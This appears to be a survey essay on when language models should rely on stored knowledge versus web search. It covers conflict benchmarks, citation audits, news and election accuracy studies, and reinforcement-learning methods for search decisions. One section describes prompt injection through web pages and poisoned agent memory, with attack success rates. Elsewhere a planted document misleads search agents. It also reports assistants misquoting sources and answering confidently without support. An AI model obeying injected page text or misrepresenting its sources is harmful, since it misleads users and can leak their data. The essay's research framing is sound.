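Much smaller models can do this too. Jan-nano, an open model with 4 billion parameters that Dao and Vu trained specifically to look things up, got 83.2% on SimpleQA with search tools in 2025, well above the 55% that gpt-5-thinking got from memory. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, got 43.4% on BrowseComp in 2025. It did far better than o1 without browsing, though not as well as OpenAI's deep research.

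In 2022, Schulman had not yet seen a tiny model succeed by relying on search. Some now do on short factual questions, where they beat much larger models that answer from memory. These questions favor small models most, because the model only has to find the answer on a page and copy it. Schulman's main reason for wanting knowledge in the weights was work that draws on many facts at once, and these tests don't show whether a small model with search can match a large one at such work.

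A small model also has less stored knowledge to use when search fails. Without the web, gpt-5-thinking-nano correctly answers about one in nine SimpleQA questions, while gpt-5-thinking correctly answers more than half.

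## How web pages and citations lead a model into error

When a model browses, errors can occur in retrieval (the search returns a false or outdated page), reading (the model misjudges or misunderstands a page) or writing (the answer contains a claim its sources don't support). In some of these cases, the model would have answered better from memory.

### When a page contradicts what the model knows

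*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often a false page makes a model give up a correct answer. The researchers had GPT-4o write about 1,300 questions from real pages on drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. Each model first answered from memory. The researchers then changed the answer in the page and asked again with that page in the model's context. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and swapped names for similar or absurd ones.

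One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in psychiatric patients, which was 30 mg on the original page. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory and 30 mg when given that page. When the dose on the page was changed to 45 mg, which is wrong but believable, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. When it was changed to an absurd 3 mg or 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg.

The table shows how the models handled conflicts in which either memory or the page was right. In the remaining cases, they gave an answer that matched neither.

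| Model | Memory right, page wrong: kept the right answer | Memory right, page wrong: copied the page | Page right, memory wrong: kept the wrong answer | Page right, memory wrong: copied the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 4% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 5% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 39% | 49% | 7% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 4% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 6% | 84% |
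| Llama-3 | 21% | 53% | 4% | 79% |

All six models were much more likely to follow a bad page than to reject a good one, partly because they were prompted to use the retrieved text to answer. GPT-4 copied pages less often when prompted to use its own judgment.

Models were slightly less likely to copy a page when they were more confident in their own answer. For every 10-point rise in the probability that a model gave its own answer, the chance that it copied the page fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues tried keeping whichever answer, with or without the page, the model was more confident in, after adjusting for the fact that models are nearly always more confident when given a page. GPT-4o's accuracy on cases where the two answers conflicted rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a wrong page fell from 30.4% of cases to 10.7%, while errors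 from keeping a wrong answer from memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when GPT-4o would have done better without the page. It answered 94.1% of questions correctly when it had the right page. With a wrong page, it could be right only if its memory was right and it kept that answer, which it did 32.7% of the time. If *m* is its accuracy from memory and *w* is the share of pages that are wrong, then

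$$\text{accuracy with a page} = 0.941 \times (1 - w) + 0.327 \times m \times w.$$

GPT-4o's accuracy from memory was 46.7%, so the page helped on average unless more than about 60% of pages were wrong. If a model instead got 90% of facts right from memory, a hypothetical figure, the page would do harm once about 6% of pages were wrong. Looking up obscure or recent facts therefore helps even when many pages are wrong, but a fairly small share of wrong pages cancels the benefit for well-known facts.

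A model that browses usually reads more than one page, which offers some protection against a false one. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to a page with a false answer, GPT-4o copied that answer 38% of the time instead of 58%. But the added documents also lowered accuracy when the page was correct, especially for Claude Opus, which fell from 94% with the correct page alone to 84% with all five.

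ClashEval's models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a result by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from stored knowledge, but only 33.7% when its context contained a highly plausible falsehood. The same paper compares two earlier experiments. Models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when a name was swapped in an existing passage, but followed fluently written false text 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, which suggests that a well-written false page is more likely to mislead a model than a clumsy one.

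Models also sometimes disregard a page that is correct. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) cites research in which large models relied too heavily on their weights and disregarded evidence that contradicted them. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), this resistance is strongest for facts that change over time or that people dispute, and how changeable a fact is predicts the resistance better than how well known it is. This is unfortunate because changing facts are a main reason to search the web.

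### Citations that do not support the sentence

In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the citations of four early AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in the engines' answers, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

Later audits use similar measures but often have a program do the checking. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search and deep research systems, defines two of them:

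$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\text{citations whose source supports the statement}}{\text{all citations in the answer}}$$

$$\text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\text{citations whose source supports the statement}}{\text{all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it}}$$

Suppose an answer contains seven citations, and in four of them the source supports the statement. Its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. If the listed sources allowed ten correct citations, its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. A model could raise its accuracy by citing sources only for the safest statements, but its thoroughness would then fall.

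*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied this kind of check to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. It split the Overviews for a set of medical questions into about 24,000 statements. Roughly half carried a citation that an automatic checker could test, and another 21% were factual statements with no citation. The checker found support for just under half of the cited statements, with 46% supported for complex questions and 52% for simple ones.

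*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three open models on unsolved biomedical questions. Nearly all of the works they cited existed, although one model, GLM-5.1, made up some identifiers, mostly for clinical trials. Of the 4,649 citations to real works, 37% supported the claim, 47% supported it partly, and 16% did not support it. Checking that a reference exists therefore catches very few citation errors.

The fault here seems to be mostly in the writing. OpenBioRQ found no detectable link between a wrong citation and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment in which van Dort and Heuss looked inside a retrieval-augmented model and found that its decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. So a model can produce a sentence from its weights and then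 attach a link to a page on the same subject. The sentence may well be true, but the citation misleads the reader about where it came from.

Automated audits also make mistakes. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites an automated check by Wu and others (2025) that found no support for about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search, a much better result than that of the AI Overviews. Differences between the checkers may explain some of the gap. In OpenBioRQ, the share of unsupportive citations was 16% with one grading model and 11% with another. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier finding that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers didn't lead to a real source, because a re-examination traced the figure to errors in the audit software. The broad finding that many citations don't fully support their sentences is more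 secure than any particular percentage, since the human checkers in 2023 found it too.

### News questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest international tests of how assistants answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four assistants. Journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

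| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The design probably inflated Gemini's rate. Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own articles where possible. Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" but linked to other outlets or to nothing, and 42% of its answers had no direct link. The four assistants were about equally accurate, with significant accuracy problems in 18–22% of answers. The graders also worked for the organizations whose articles the assistants were asked to use, and the EBU uses the results to argue for regulation.

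The study had no comparison without web access, so whether the model would have done better from memory is a matter of judgment. The table sorts four of the study's examples.

| Answer | What the source contained | Where the fault lay | Likely result from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was underway in Oxford | A BBC article from 2006 | Retrieval | Better, since nothing would have made an old trial look current |
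| Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered fentanyl-related goods | The tariffs were a punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking | Reading | No better, since the tariffs were only months old |
| Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death | The date of his death | Reading | The same wrong pope |
| Perplexity reworded a union leader's statement inside quotation marks | The original wording | Writing | Worse, with no text to copy from |

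Copilot's answer about the pope repeated an outdated fact even though the model had the correction available. Perplexity's altered quotation was one of many quotation errors. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant errors in the quotes.

Leaving aside sourcing, the assistants had the most trouble with fast-moving stories. Their answers had significant problems 47% of the time when they were asked how many people had died in that spring's earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 9% when they were asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. They could have answered the World Cup question from memory but needed the web for the earthquake, so the web was least reliable for the questions that most depended on it.

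The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in six months, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance in samples of 362 and 237 answers. The assistants have changed a great deal since the 2025 test, so its rates are a poor guide to current products.

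Web access also seems to have made assistants less likely to decline questions. They refused 0.5% of the questions in the 2025 study, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% to 0% in the year to August 2025 as they adopted live search, according to the EBU. A model that has found even a poor page always has material for an answer. The EBU's reviewers complained that assistants filled gaps with explanation where a good journalist would have admitted that nobody knew.

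### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good sent common Google searches about 63 close races to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in the US midterm elections were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of the voting answers, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

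The choice of chatbot affected accuracy more than the question did. About a third of Claude's answers on voting, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's were wrong or outdated. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the nonprofit did part of its research through the developer interface instead of the public app. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's responses from both interfaces and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

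Neither side's published reply settles whether Claude was searching the web, which a developer has to switch on. Some evidence suggests it was, at least part of the time. Claude repeated figures that its weights are unlikely to have contained, from a polling firm that first appeared in June 2026. Earlier in the year, Anthropic reported that two Claude models searched for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. If Claude searched as often in October, and got every unsearched question wrong, those questions would account for at most 8 of the roughly 33 wrong answers per 100. Most of the errors would then have come from bad pages or misreading good ones. If search was off for many of the voting questions, however, Claude's error rate is evidence against relying on memory, not against browsing.

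Memory alone would probably not have helped, because deadlines change from one election to the next. A better remedy is to control which source the model reads. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their assistants would use voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), Democracy Works compiles the information with state and local officials and monitors it for changes. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Claude. These arrangements are closer to the retrieval-augmented generation of 2020, which used a fixed collection of documents, than to browsing. Gardner's figures appeared on October 26, too soon to show much of the arrangements' effect.

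Other tests that year produced higher error rates. Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that nearly a third of answers about voting in one test were incomplete or outdated. In a test by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The rates differ partly because the tests asked different questions and differed in what they counted as failures, such as missing information.

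### Polls that nobody had taken

The polling firm that Claude had quoted, Wedgewood Polls, admitted on October 20, 2026, to fabricating survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) searched the answers it had collected since July and found Wedgewood's numbers in 869 of them, about 0.6% of the total, covering 15 races. Copilot repeated them most often (298 answers), followed by ChatGPT (258) and Claude (147). Gemini repeated them in only 13.

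None of the answers cited Wedgewood's own website. Most cited poll aggregators, such as 270toWin, that had listed Wedgewood's numbers alongside real ones. The New York Times had included them too. The models had found relevant pages and copied the numbers correctly, so the error came from the web. A model answering from memory would have had no recent polls to offer, which in this case was better than offering a fabricated one.

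Models do better when other pages expose the falsehood. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked chatbots about false stories, some from Russian campaigns. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three quarters of a class managed this with an ordinary search engine. Nobody had exposed Wedgewood before October 20, so a search before then could not have found a warning.

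### Text on a page that is aimed at the model

Prompt injection, which OpenAI's testers found in ChatGPT's plugins in 2023, can also come from a web page. The page and the user's request enter the model's context as one stretch of text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell information from instructions. It can therefore misread a page even when opening that page was a sensible choice. Answering from weights avoids this problem because no outside page enters the context.

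Text can change a model's answer without containing instructions. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) put corrections to older text in a model's context. When the corrections named the question directly, the model adopted false ones nearly as readily as true ones. Whoever controls the wording of such updates can therefore largely control the answer. The paper also cites attacks on AI agents' stored notes in which content screening failed to catch the planted entries.

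Advertisers have also begun to write for AI agents. Time publishes a version of Nix's voting article labeled for AI agents, which opens with a sponsored list of facts about the Project Management Institute. The list is marked as advertising and appears harmless, but a model that retrieves the page for voting information also processes the advertisement.

Developers train models to ignore instructions found in pages, filter what the models read, and limit what they can do without the user's approval. In August 2025, Anthropic tested attacks on a version of Claude that uses a web browser, and its safeguards cut the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. By November it reported a rate of about 1% with a newer model and better safeguards, and warned that this was still a meaningful risk. Even a low rate matters because an attacker can try the same trick on a very large number of users. If a model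 can only read pages and write an answer, the worst result is usually a wrong answer, but a model with access to email or private files can leak them. OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode for this reason.

### Whether readers check

Defenders of browsing can reply that a visible source lets the reader catch the mistake. The EBU's journalists did this when they opened the White House page on tariffs and saw that Gemini had misread it.

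Few ordinary readers seem to open the sources that an AI answer cites. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Many of them may have wanted only a quick fact, and people who use chatbots for research may check more often. But a citation doesn't directly protect readers from an error if they never open the source.

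People who trust AI answers are less likely to check them. The EBU cites separate BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately.

Readers can't always verify an answer by opening its citations. Some links in the EBU's test led to pages that had never existed, and others to articles behind paywalls. Gardner reports that when chatbots answered voting questions in Spanish, only 15% of their citations to official sources led to a page in Spanish. Someone who opened 270toWin to check a Wedgewood poll would have found the same false number there.

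Citations may do more good through the few people who check them systematically. Innovating for the Public Good could trace the Wedgewood figures to particular websites because the answers listed their sources. Once those sites remove the polls, later searches can return the corrected tables without anyone retraining a model.

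## Teaching a model when to search

A web page can supply a fact the model lacks, but it can also lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, as Wu and colleagues found in ClashEval. A model therefore does best if it searches only when the web is likely to help. A simple formula gives the conditions for when a search is worth making.

### When a search pays for itself

Suppose a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly from memory and a chance q of answering it correctly after searching. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs w points, and searching costs c points, which cover the fee, the extra text to read and the user's wait. A model that answers from memory can expect p − (1 − p)w points, as under the scoring that rewards "I don't know", and a model that searches first can expect

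$$q - (1 - q)w - c.$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves (q − p) + (q − p)w − c, so searching pays when

$$(q - p)(1 + w) > c.$$

The factor is 1 + w because each error that a search corrects both earns a point and avoids a penalty.

In the TriviaQA test of WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 0.587 without browsing (p) and 0.695 with it (q). If wrong answers do no harm (w = 0), browsing was worth 0.108 points per question. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (w = 1), it was worth 0.216. If a right answer is worth 20 cents and a search costs one cent (c = 0.05), the gain from searching exceeds its cost in both cases.

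For a well-known fact, such as the capital of France, p might be 0.99 and q only 0.97, because the model occasionally misreads a page. With w = 1, the left side of the rule is −0.04, so searching would lower the expected score even if there were no penalty for searching.

The average can be good even when there are many questions like this one. Suppose that 40 of every 100 quiz questions are about well-known facts, and that the model gets 39 of them right from memory but only 37 after searching. On the other 60, searching raises correct answers from 19.7 to 32.5. This split is invented, but the totals match WebGPT's averages. The table compares three policies, with w = 1 and c = 0.05.

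| Policy | Right answers per 100 | Questions searched | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 58.7 | 0 | 17.4 |
| Always search | 69.5 | 100 | 34.0 |
| Search only for the 60 less familiar questions | 71.5 | 60 | 40.0 |

Always searching nearly doubles the score, but selective searching does better still, with more right answers and 40% fewer searches.

The model can also answer "I don't know" and score 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model's average score per question on TriviaQA is −0.65 when it answers from memory and −0.22 when it searches, before any deduction for searching. Both are below 0, so a model that can't separate easy questions from hard ones would score highest by declining them all.

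In practice nobody knows p and q for an individual question, so a developer has to estimate them or find a substitute.

### Searching only for obscure subjects

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a subject's popularity as the substitute. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by sampling 16 kinds of facts from Wikidata and putting them into templates such as "Who was the director of [film]?" They measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Page views are available without access to the model's training data, unlike the document counts that Kandpal and colleagues used.

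They asked a version of GPT-3 each question twice, once from memory and once with the best-matching Wikipedia paragraph in its context.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Adding a retrieved paragraph corrected the model's answer on 17% of the questions and turned a right answer wrong on 10%, for a net gain of 7 points. A system that always chose the better of the two answers would have gained 17 points over memory alone. Most of the new errors came from poor retrieval. The paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions it helped with but for only 14% of those it made worse. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects, while for popular ones the model did as well or better from memory.

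Mallen and colleagues therefore had the system retrieve a paragraph only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each kind of fact, using practice questions to find the value that gave the highest accuracy. The best version reached 46.5%, which was 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. (For popular subjects, this version had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering, so not all of the gain comes from skipping retrieval.)

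The threshold also roughly halved the cost of running GPT-3, because prompts without a retrieved paragraph are shorter. With a keyword-based search method, GPT-3 needed retrieved text for only 40% of the questions. The savings were smaller on EntityQuestions, a dataset with few popular subjects, where the threshold cut costs by 15% without reducing accuracy. Small models gained little because their memory was rarely better than the retrieved text, so they had to look up almost everything.

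Popularity is a crude guide outside such a test. The system has to identify the subject of each question, which is easy with templates but harder with ordinary users' questions. Popularity also doesn't indicate whether a fact has changed. Many people read about a head of government, so a model that uses a popularity threshold could answer from memory just after an election has replaced the incumbent.

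### Letting the model ask for a search

In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) let the model itself decide when to retrieve. For each sentence of its answer, the model chooses whether to write a special marker that triggers retrieval. If it does, it writes a version of the sentence for each retrieved passage and adds markers that rate whether the passage is relevant and whether it supports the sentence. The system uses these ratings to pick the best version.

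To teach the model when to write the retrieval marker, Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether outside documents would improve the answers to thousands of sample requests. They trained a smaller model to imitate these judgments and used it to insert markers into the training text. A developer can set how probable the marker must be before the trained system runs a search.

The weakness of this method is that GPT-4 judged whether documents would help in general, not whether this model had already stored the fact. Gao's calculator example illustrates the same problem with copying decisions.

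With reinforcement learning, a model can learn when to search from its own successes and failures. In *Search-R1* (2025), the model reasons in writing, can issue a search query at any point, and continues reasoning with the results. Two models trained this way outperformed ordinary retrieval-augmented generation by 41% and 20% in relative terms.

However, Search-R1 did not learn to be selective. When Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) retested a 7-billion-parameter version in *AdaSearch*, it searched for every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. Its training rewarded right answers and did not penalize searches (c was 0 in the rule), so it discouraged a search only when searching made the answer worse.

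### How AdaSearch separates the decision from the answer

Lin and colleagues trained the model to answer questions and to decide when to search in separate stages. In the first stage, the model answers each training question under two prompts, one telling it to use its own knowledge and the other letting it search. In both cases, a right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer receives 0, with no penalty for searching.

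The second stage trains the decision. The model first answers each training question several times from memory, and the program calculates

$$\text{solve rate} = \frac{\text{right answers from memory}}{\text{attempts from memory}}.$$

If the solve rate for a question is at least 0.5, the question is labeled "yes", meaning that the model's knowledge is sufficient. Otherwise it is labeled "no". The model is then given a new prompt to reason step by step about whether its knowledge is sufficient and finish with "yes" or "no". It receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. Unlike GPT-4's labels for Self-RAG, these labels reflect what this particular model can recall.

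When a user asks a question, the trained model first assesses whether it can answer from memory. It then starts again with the memory prompt if its assessment is "yes", or the search prompt if it is "no". When asked which designer is famous for red-soled shoes, AdaSearch named Christian Louboutin in its assessment, output "yes" and answered correctly from memory, while Search-R1 looked it up. When asked which civil parish contains the English village of Southrey, AdaSearch output "no", searched, and found the right answer, Bardney.

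Lin and colleagues compared AdaSearch with several other ways of rewarding a model. They trained models with each method on 8,192 questions, half easy and half hard for the original model, and tested them on seven question sets, including TriviaQA, PopQA and four that require combining several facts. The models could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to three times per question. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters.

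| Method | What training rewards | Accuracy | Decision score | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | Right answers | 23.1% | 23.1 | 0 |
| Search-R1 | Right answers | 38.1% | 0.1 | 1.64 |
| Naive Shaping | Right answers, minus 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 47.3 | 0.77 |
| Decision Shaping | Right answers, plus 0.5 for the correct choice about searching | 34.1% | 51.3 | 1.00 |
| IKEA | Right answers, with a bonus for few searches; a small bonus for searching before a wrong answer | 35.3% | 47.7 | 0.88 |
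| AdaSearch | Right answers, then correct decisions | 36.0% | 54.0 | 1.08 |

The decision score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the percentage of questions the model could answer from memory, out of those where it skipped the search. Recall is the percentage of questions where it skipped the search, out of those it could answer from memory. Search-R1 nearly always searches, so its recall is almost 0, which brings its score close to 0 too.

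AdaSearch made 34% fewer searches than Search-R1 and answered 20% faster, even with the extra decision step, but its accuracy was 2.1 points lower. The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were similar, with 39.0% accuracy for AdaSearch and 40.7% for Search-R1.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the penalty for each search. If w is 1, Search-R1's extra accuracy is worth 0.021 × 2 = 0.042 points per question. At a penalty of 0.05 points per search, its 0.56 extra searches lose it 0.028 points, so always searching still scores slightly higher. AdaSearch scores higher once the penalty exceeds 0.075 points per search, which is equivalent to one cent per search when a right answer is worth about 13 cents. This calculation leaves out the risk from bad pages. When Lin and colleagues planted a harmful document at the top of the first search results, it misled Search-R1 in 91.7% of cases and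 AdaSearch in 76.7%, partly because AdaSearch searched less often.

AdaSearch's decisions are also unreliable. Its average precision was 45%, so when it chose to rely on memory, its answer was wrong more than half the time. Raising the required solve rate from 0.5 to 0.9 increased precision to 56% and accuracy to 36.8%, but it also increased searches to 1.21 per question.

A fixed solve rate also ignores part of the decision rule, which can be rewritten as

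$$\text{search if} \quad p < q - \frac{c}{1 + w}.$$

AdaSearch searches whenever p is below 0.5, regardless of how likely the search is to succeed. When asked for the birth year of the director of the film *Panic 5 Bravo*, the model correctly judged its stored knowledge insufficient. It then found a different film called *Panic* and gave the birth year of that film's director. For a question like this, q may be as low as p, and the best response may be to decline to answer.

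### Why a flat charge for searching fails

Naive Shaping had the lowest accuracy of the methods that could search, although it seems to follow the decision rule closely. It penalizes the model for each search, and training balances that penalty against the benefit of searching. Without searching, its model named Alexander McQueen as the designer of the red-soled shoes and invented a parish called Little Sleaford. Raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.25 per search reduced searches from 0.77 to 0.67 per question and accuracy from 33.2% to 32.1%. Lin and colleagues argue that the model learns to avoid searching in general because the reward doesn't directly indicate which searches were unnecessary.

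In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first rewarded a model only for right answers, and by the 50th training step it was searching for almost every question. Eventually, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. When they added a fixed penalty for searching, the model searched much less and training collapsed around step 250.

They also found that the right decision changes as the model learns. Between steps 100 and 300, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3%. Labels from before training would therefore penalize it for skipping searches it no longer needs.

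SAAS deals with this by testing the current model on each training question with search turned off and with it turned on:

- If at least two attempts without search are right, every search counts against the model.
- If no attempt without search is right but some with search are, only searches beyond the smallest number that produced a right answer count against it.
- In all other cases, searching carries no penalty.

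The penalties apply only to fully correct answers, so a model can't gain by skipping a search and guessing wrongly. They also begin only after accuracy has stopped improving. When Tang and colleagues applied them from the start, average accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%.

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, SAAS was both more accurate than Search-R1 (45.8% against 41.2%) and more economical (1.13 searches per question against 1.47). The 7-billion-parameter version got 48.7% with 0.97 searches. The most accurate rival, HiPRAG, got 49.8% with 2.19. At w = 1 and 0.05 points per search, HiPRAG's extra accuracy is worth 0.022 points and its extra searches cost 0.061, so SAAS comes out ahead. (These accuracies aren't comparable with AdaSearch's, because Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade answers while Lin and colleagues required an exact match.)

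SAAS measures success with and without search, so it comes closer than AdaSearch to estimating both p and q. It still searched on 46% of the questions the larger model could have answered from memory.

Some questions have no answer that a search could find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable half included questions about the future, questions with false premises ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and ambiguous questions ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable questions, search lowered the share of appropriate responses, such as "I don't know" or a request for clarification, from 54.7% to 47.7%.

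Xie and colleagues also calculated how much computing each correct response took, using

$$\frac{\text{tokens written} + 0.25 \times \text{tokens read} + 500 \times \text{searches}}{\text{correct responses}},$$

where each quantity is a total over all questions and an appropriate refusal counts as correct. Search doubled the average from 382 to 765. For OpenAI's o4-mini, most of the improvement in answers came from the first search, and accuracy leveled off after about seven, while the cost kept rising.

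These results complicate one of AdaSearch's successes. Lin and colleagues gave it questions that nobody can answer and counted a decision to search as correct, because the model could not answer them from memory. AdaSearch chose to search every time. By Xie and colleagues' standard, many such searches are wasteful and may lead the model to answer. *KbSD* (2026) proposes training for four situations, depending on whether the model's memory is reliable and whether the retrieved evidence is. If neither is, the model should refuse to answer.

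### Whether models know what they know

The decision rule works only if the model estimates p well. If q is 0.9, w is 1 and c is 0.05, the model should search whenever p is below 0.875. If p is really 0.6 but the model estimates it at 0.95, it skips the search and loses an expected 0.55 points. If p is really 0.95 but the model estimates it at 0.6, it searches needlessly and loses an expected 0.15 points, so overconfidence loses more points in this example.

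Calibration isn't enough, because the model's confidence also has to separate the questions it is likely to get right from the ones it isn't. If GPT-3 estimated a 58.7% chance of being right on every TriviaQA question, its confidence would match its average accuracy, but the search rule would make the same decision for every question.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. These estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did better. The estimates improved further when the model saw several of its own answers before judging one.

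A second experiment by Kadavath and colleagues is more relevant to deciding whether to search. They trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. The predictions worked well on questions like those in training. A model trained only on trivia could also predict to some extent which math and coding problems it could solve, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated there. A developer who trains a model's search decisions on quiz questions therefore can't assume that its confidence will be accurate on other kinds, such as legal questions.

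Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts its own success has only learned which questions are hard for everyone. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other model's, which suggests some knowledge of its own limits.

The predicted chance of success also rose when the researchers put a relevant source in the model's context. This estimate could help a model decide when to stop searching, because a high value after reading one page suggests another page would add little. It is less useful for deciding whether to start, because the model has not yet seen what the search will return.

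A model's confidence in its decision about whether to search can also differ from its confidence in its answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which one was too high and the other too low, so correcting one would not correct the other. It recommends separate thresholds because a wasted search and a false answer do different amounts of harm.

### Confident errors and outdated facts

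AdaSearch's clearest failure involves the Victorian novel *Lady Audley's Secret*, by Mary Elizabeth Braddon. In its assessment, the model wrote that the author was "Mrs. Wilkie Collins" and that it could confirm this. It decided that it didn't need to search and gave the same wrong name in its answer. Reasoning before the decision didn't help, because the reasoning drew on the same false memory. Asking the model several times might not help either, since it could repeat the name every time.

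Training can reduce confident mistakes, because a model that makes one on a training question gets a low solve rate there and learns to search. But nobody can measure the solve rate on a new question without knowing its answer, so the model has to recognize when the question resembles ones it got wrong before.

The opposite error, an unnecessary search, can be less of a mistake than it looks. The model treated Javier Alva Orlandini, a Peruvian politician, as unfamiliar and searched for his occupation. When made to answer from memory, it correctly guessed "politician" but called him Mexican. Lin and colleagues' scoring counts the search as unnecessary because the occupation was right, but a careful person would probably have looked him up too.

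Outdated facts are harder to catch because the model's memory may be accurate as of its cutoff. If r is the chance that its answer was right at the cutoff, and s is the chance that the fact has not changed since, then

$$p \approx r \times s.$$

Suppose a model recalls a governor's name with r = 0.98, but there is an even chance that someone else has taken office since. The recalled name then has about a 0.49 chance of being right. If the model's estimate p reflects only recall, p will be 0.98 and the model won't search. With the same q, w and c as before, its expected score will be 0.77 points lower than if it had searched.

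Estimating s requires some idea of how much time has passed. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year and also inferred it from the verb tenses the models used for events in different years. Both methods gave a year close to the end of the models' training data. Further training easily changed the year models stated, but it changed the year implied by their verb tenses to the intended one in only one of eight models. A model may therefore state the right date and still treat its old information as current.

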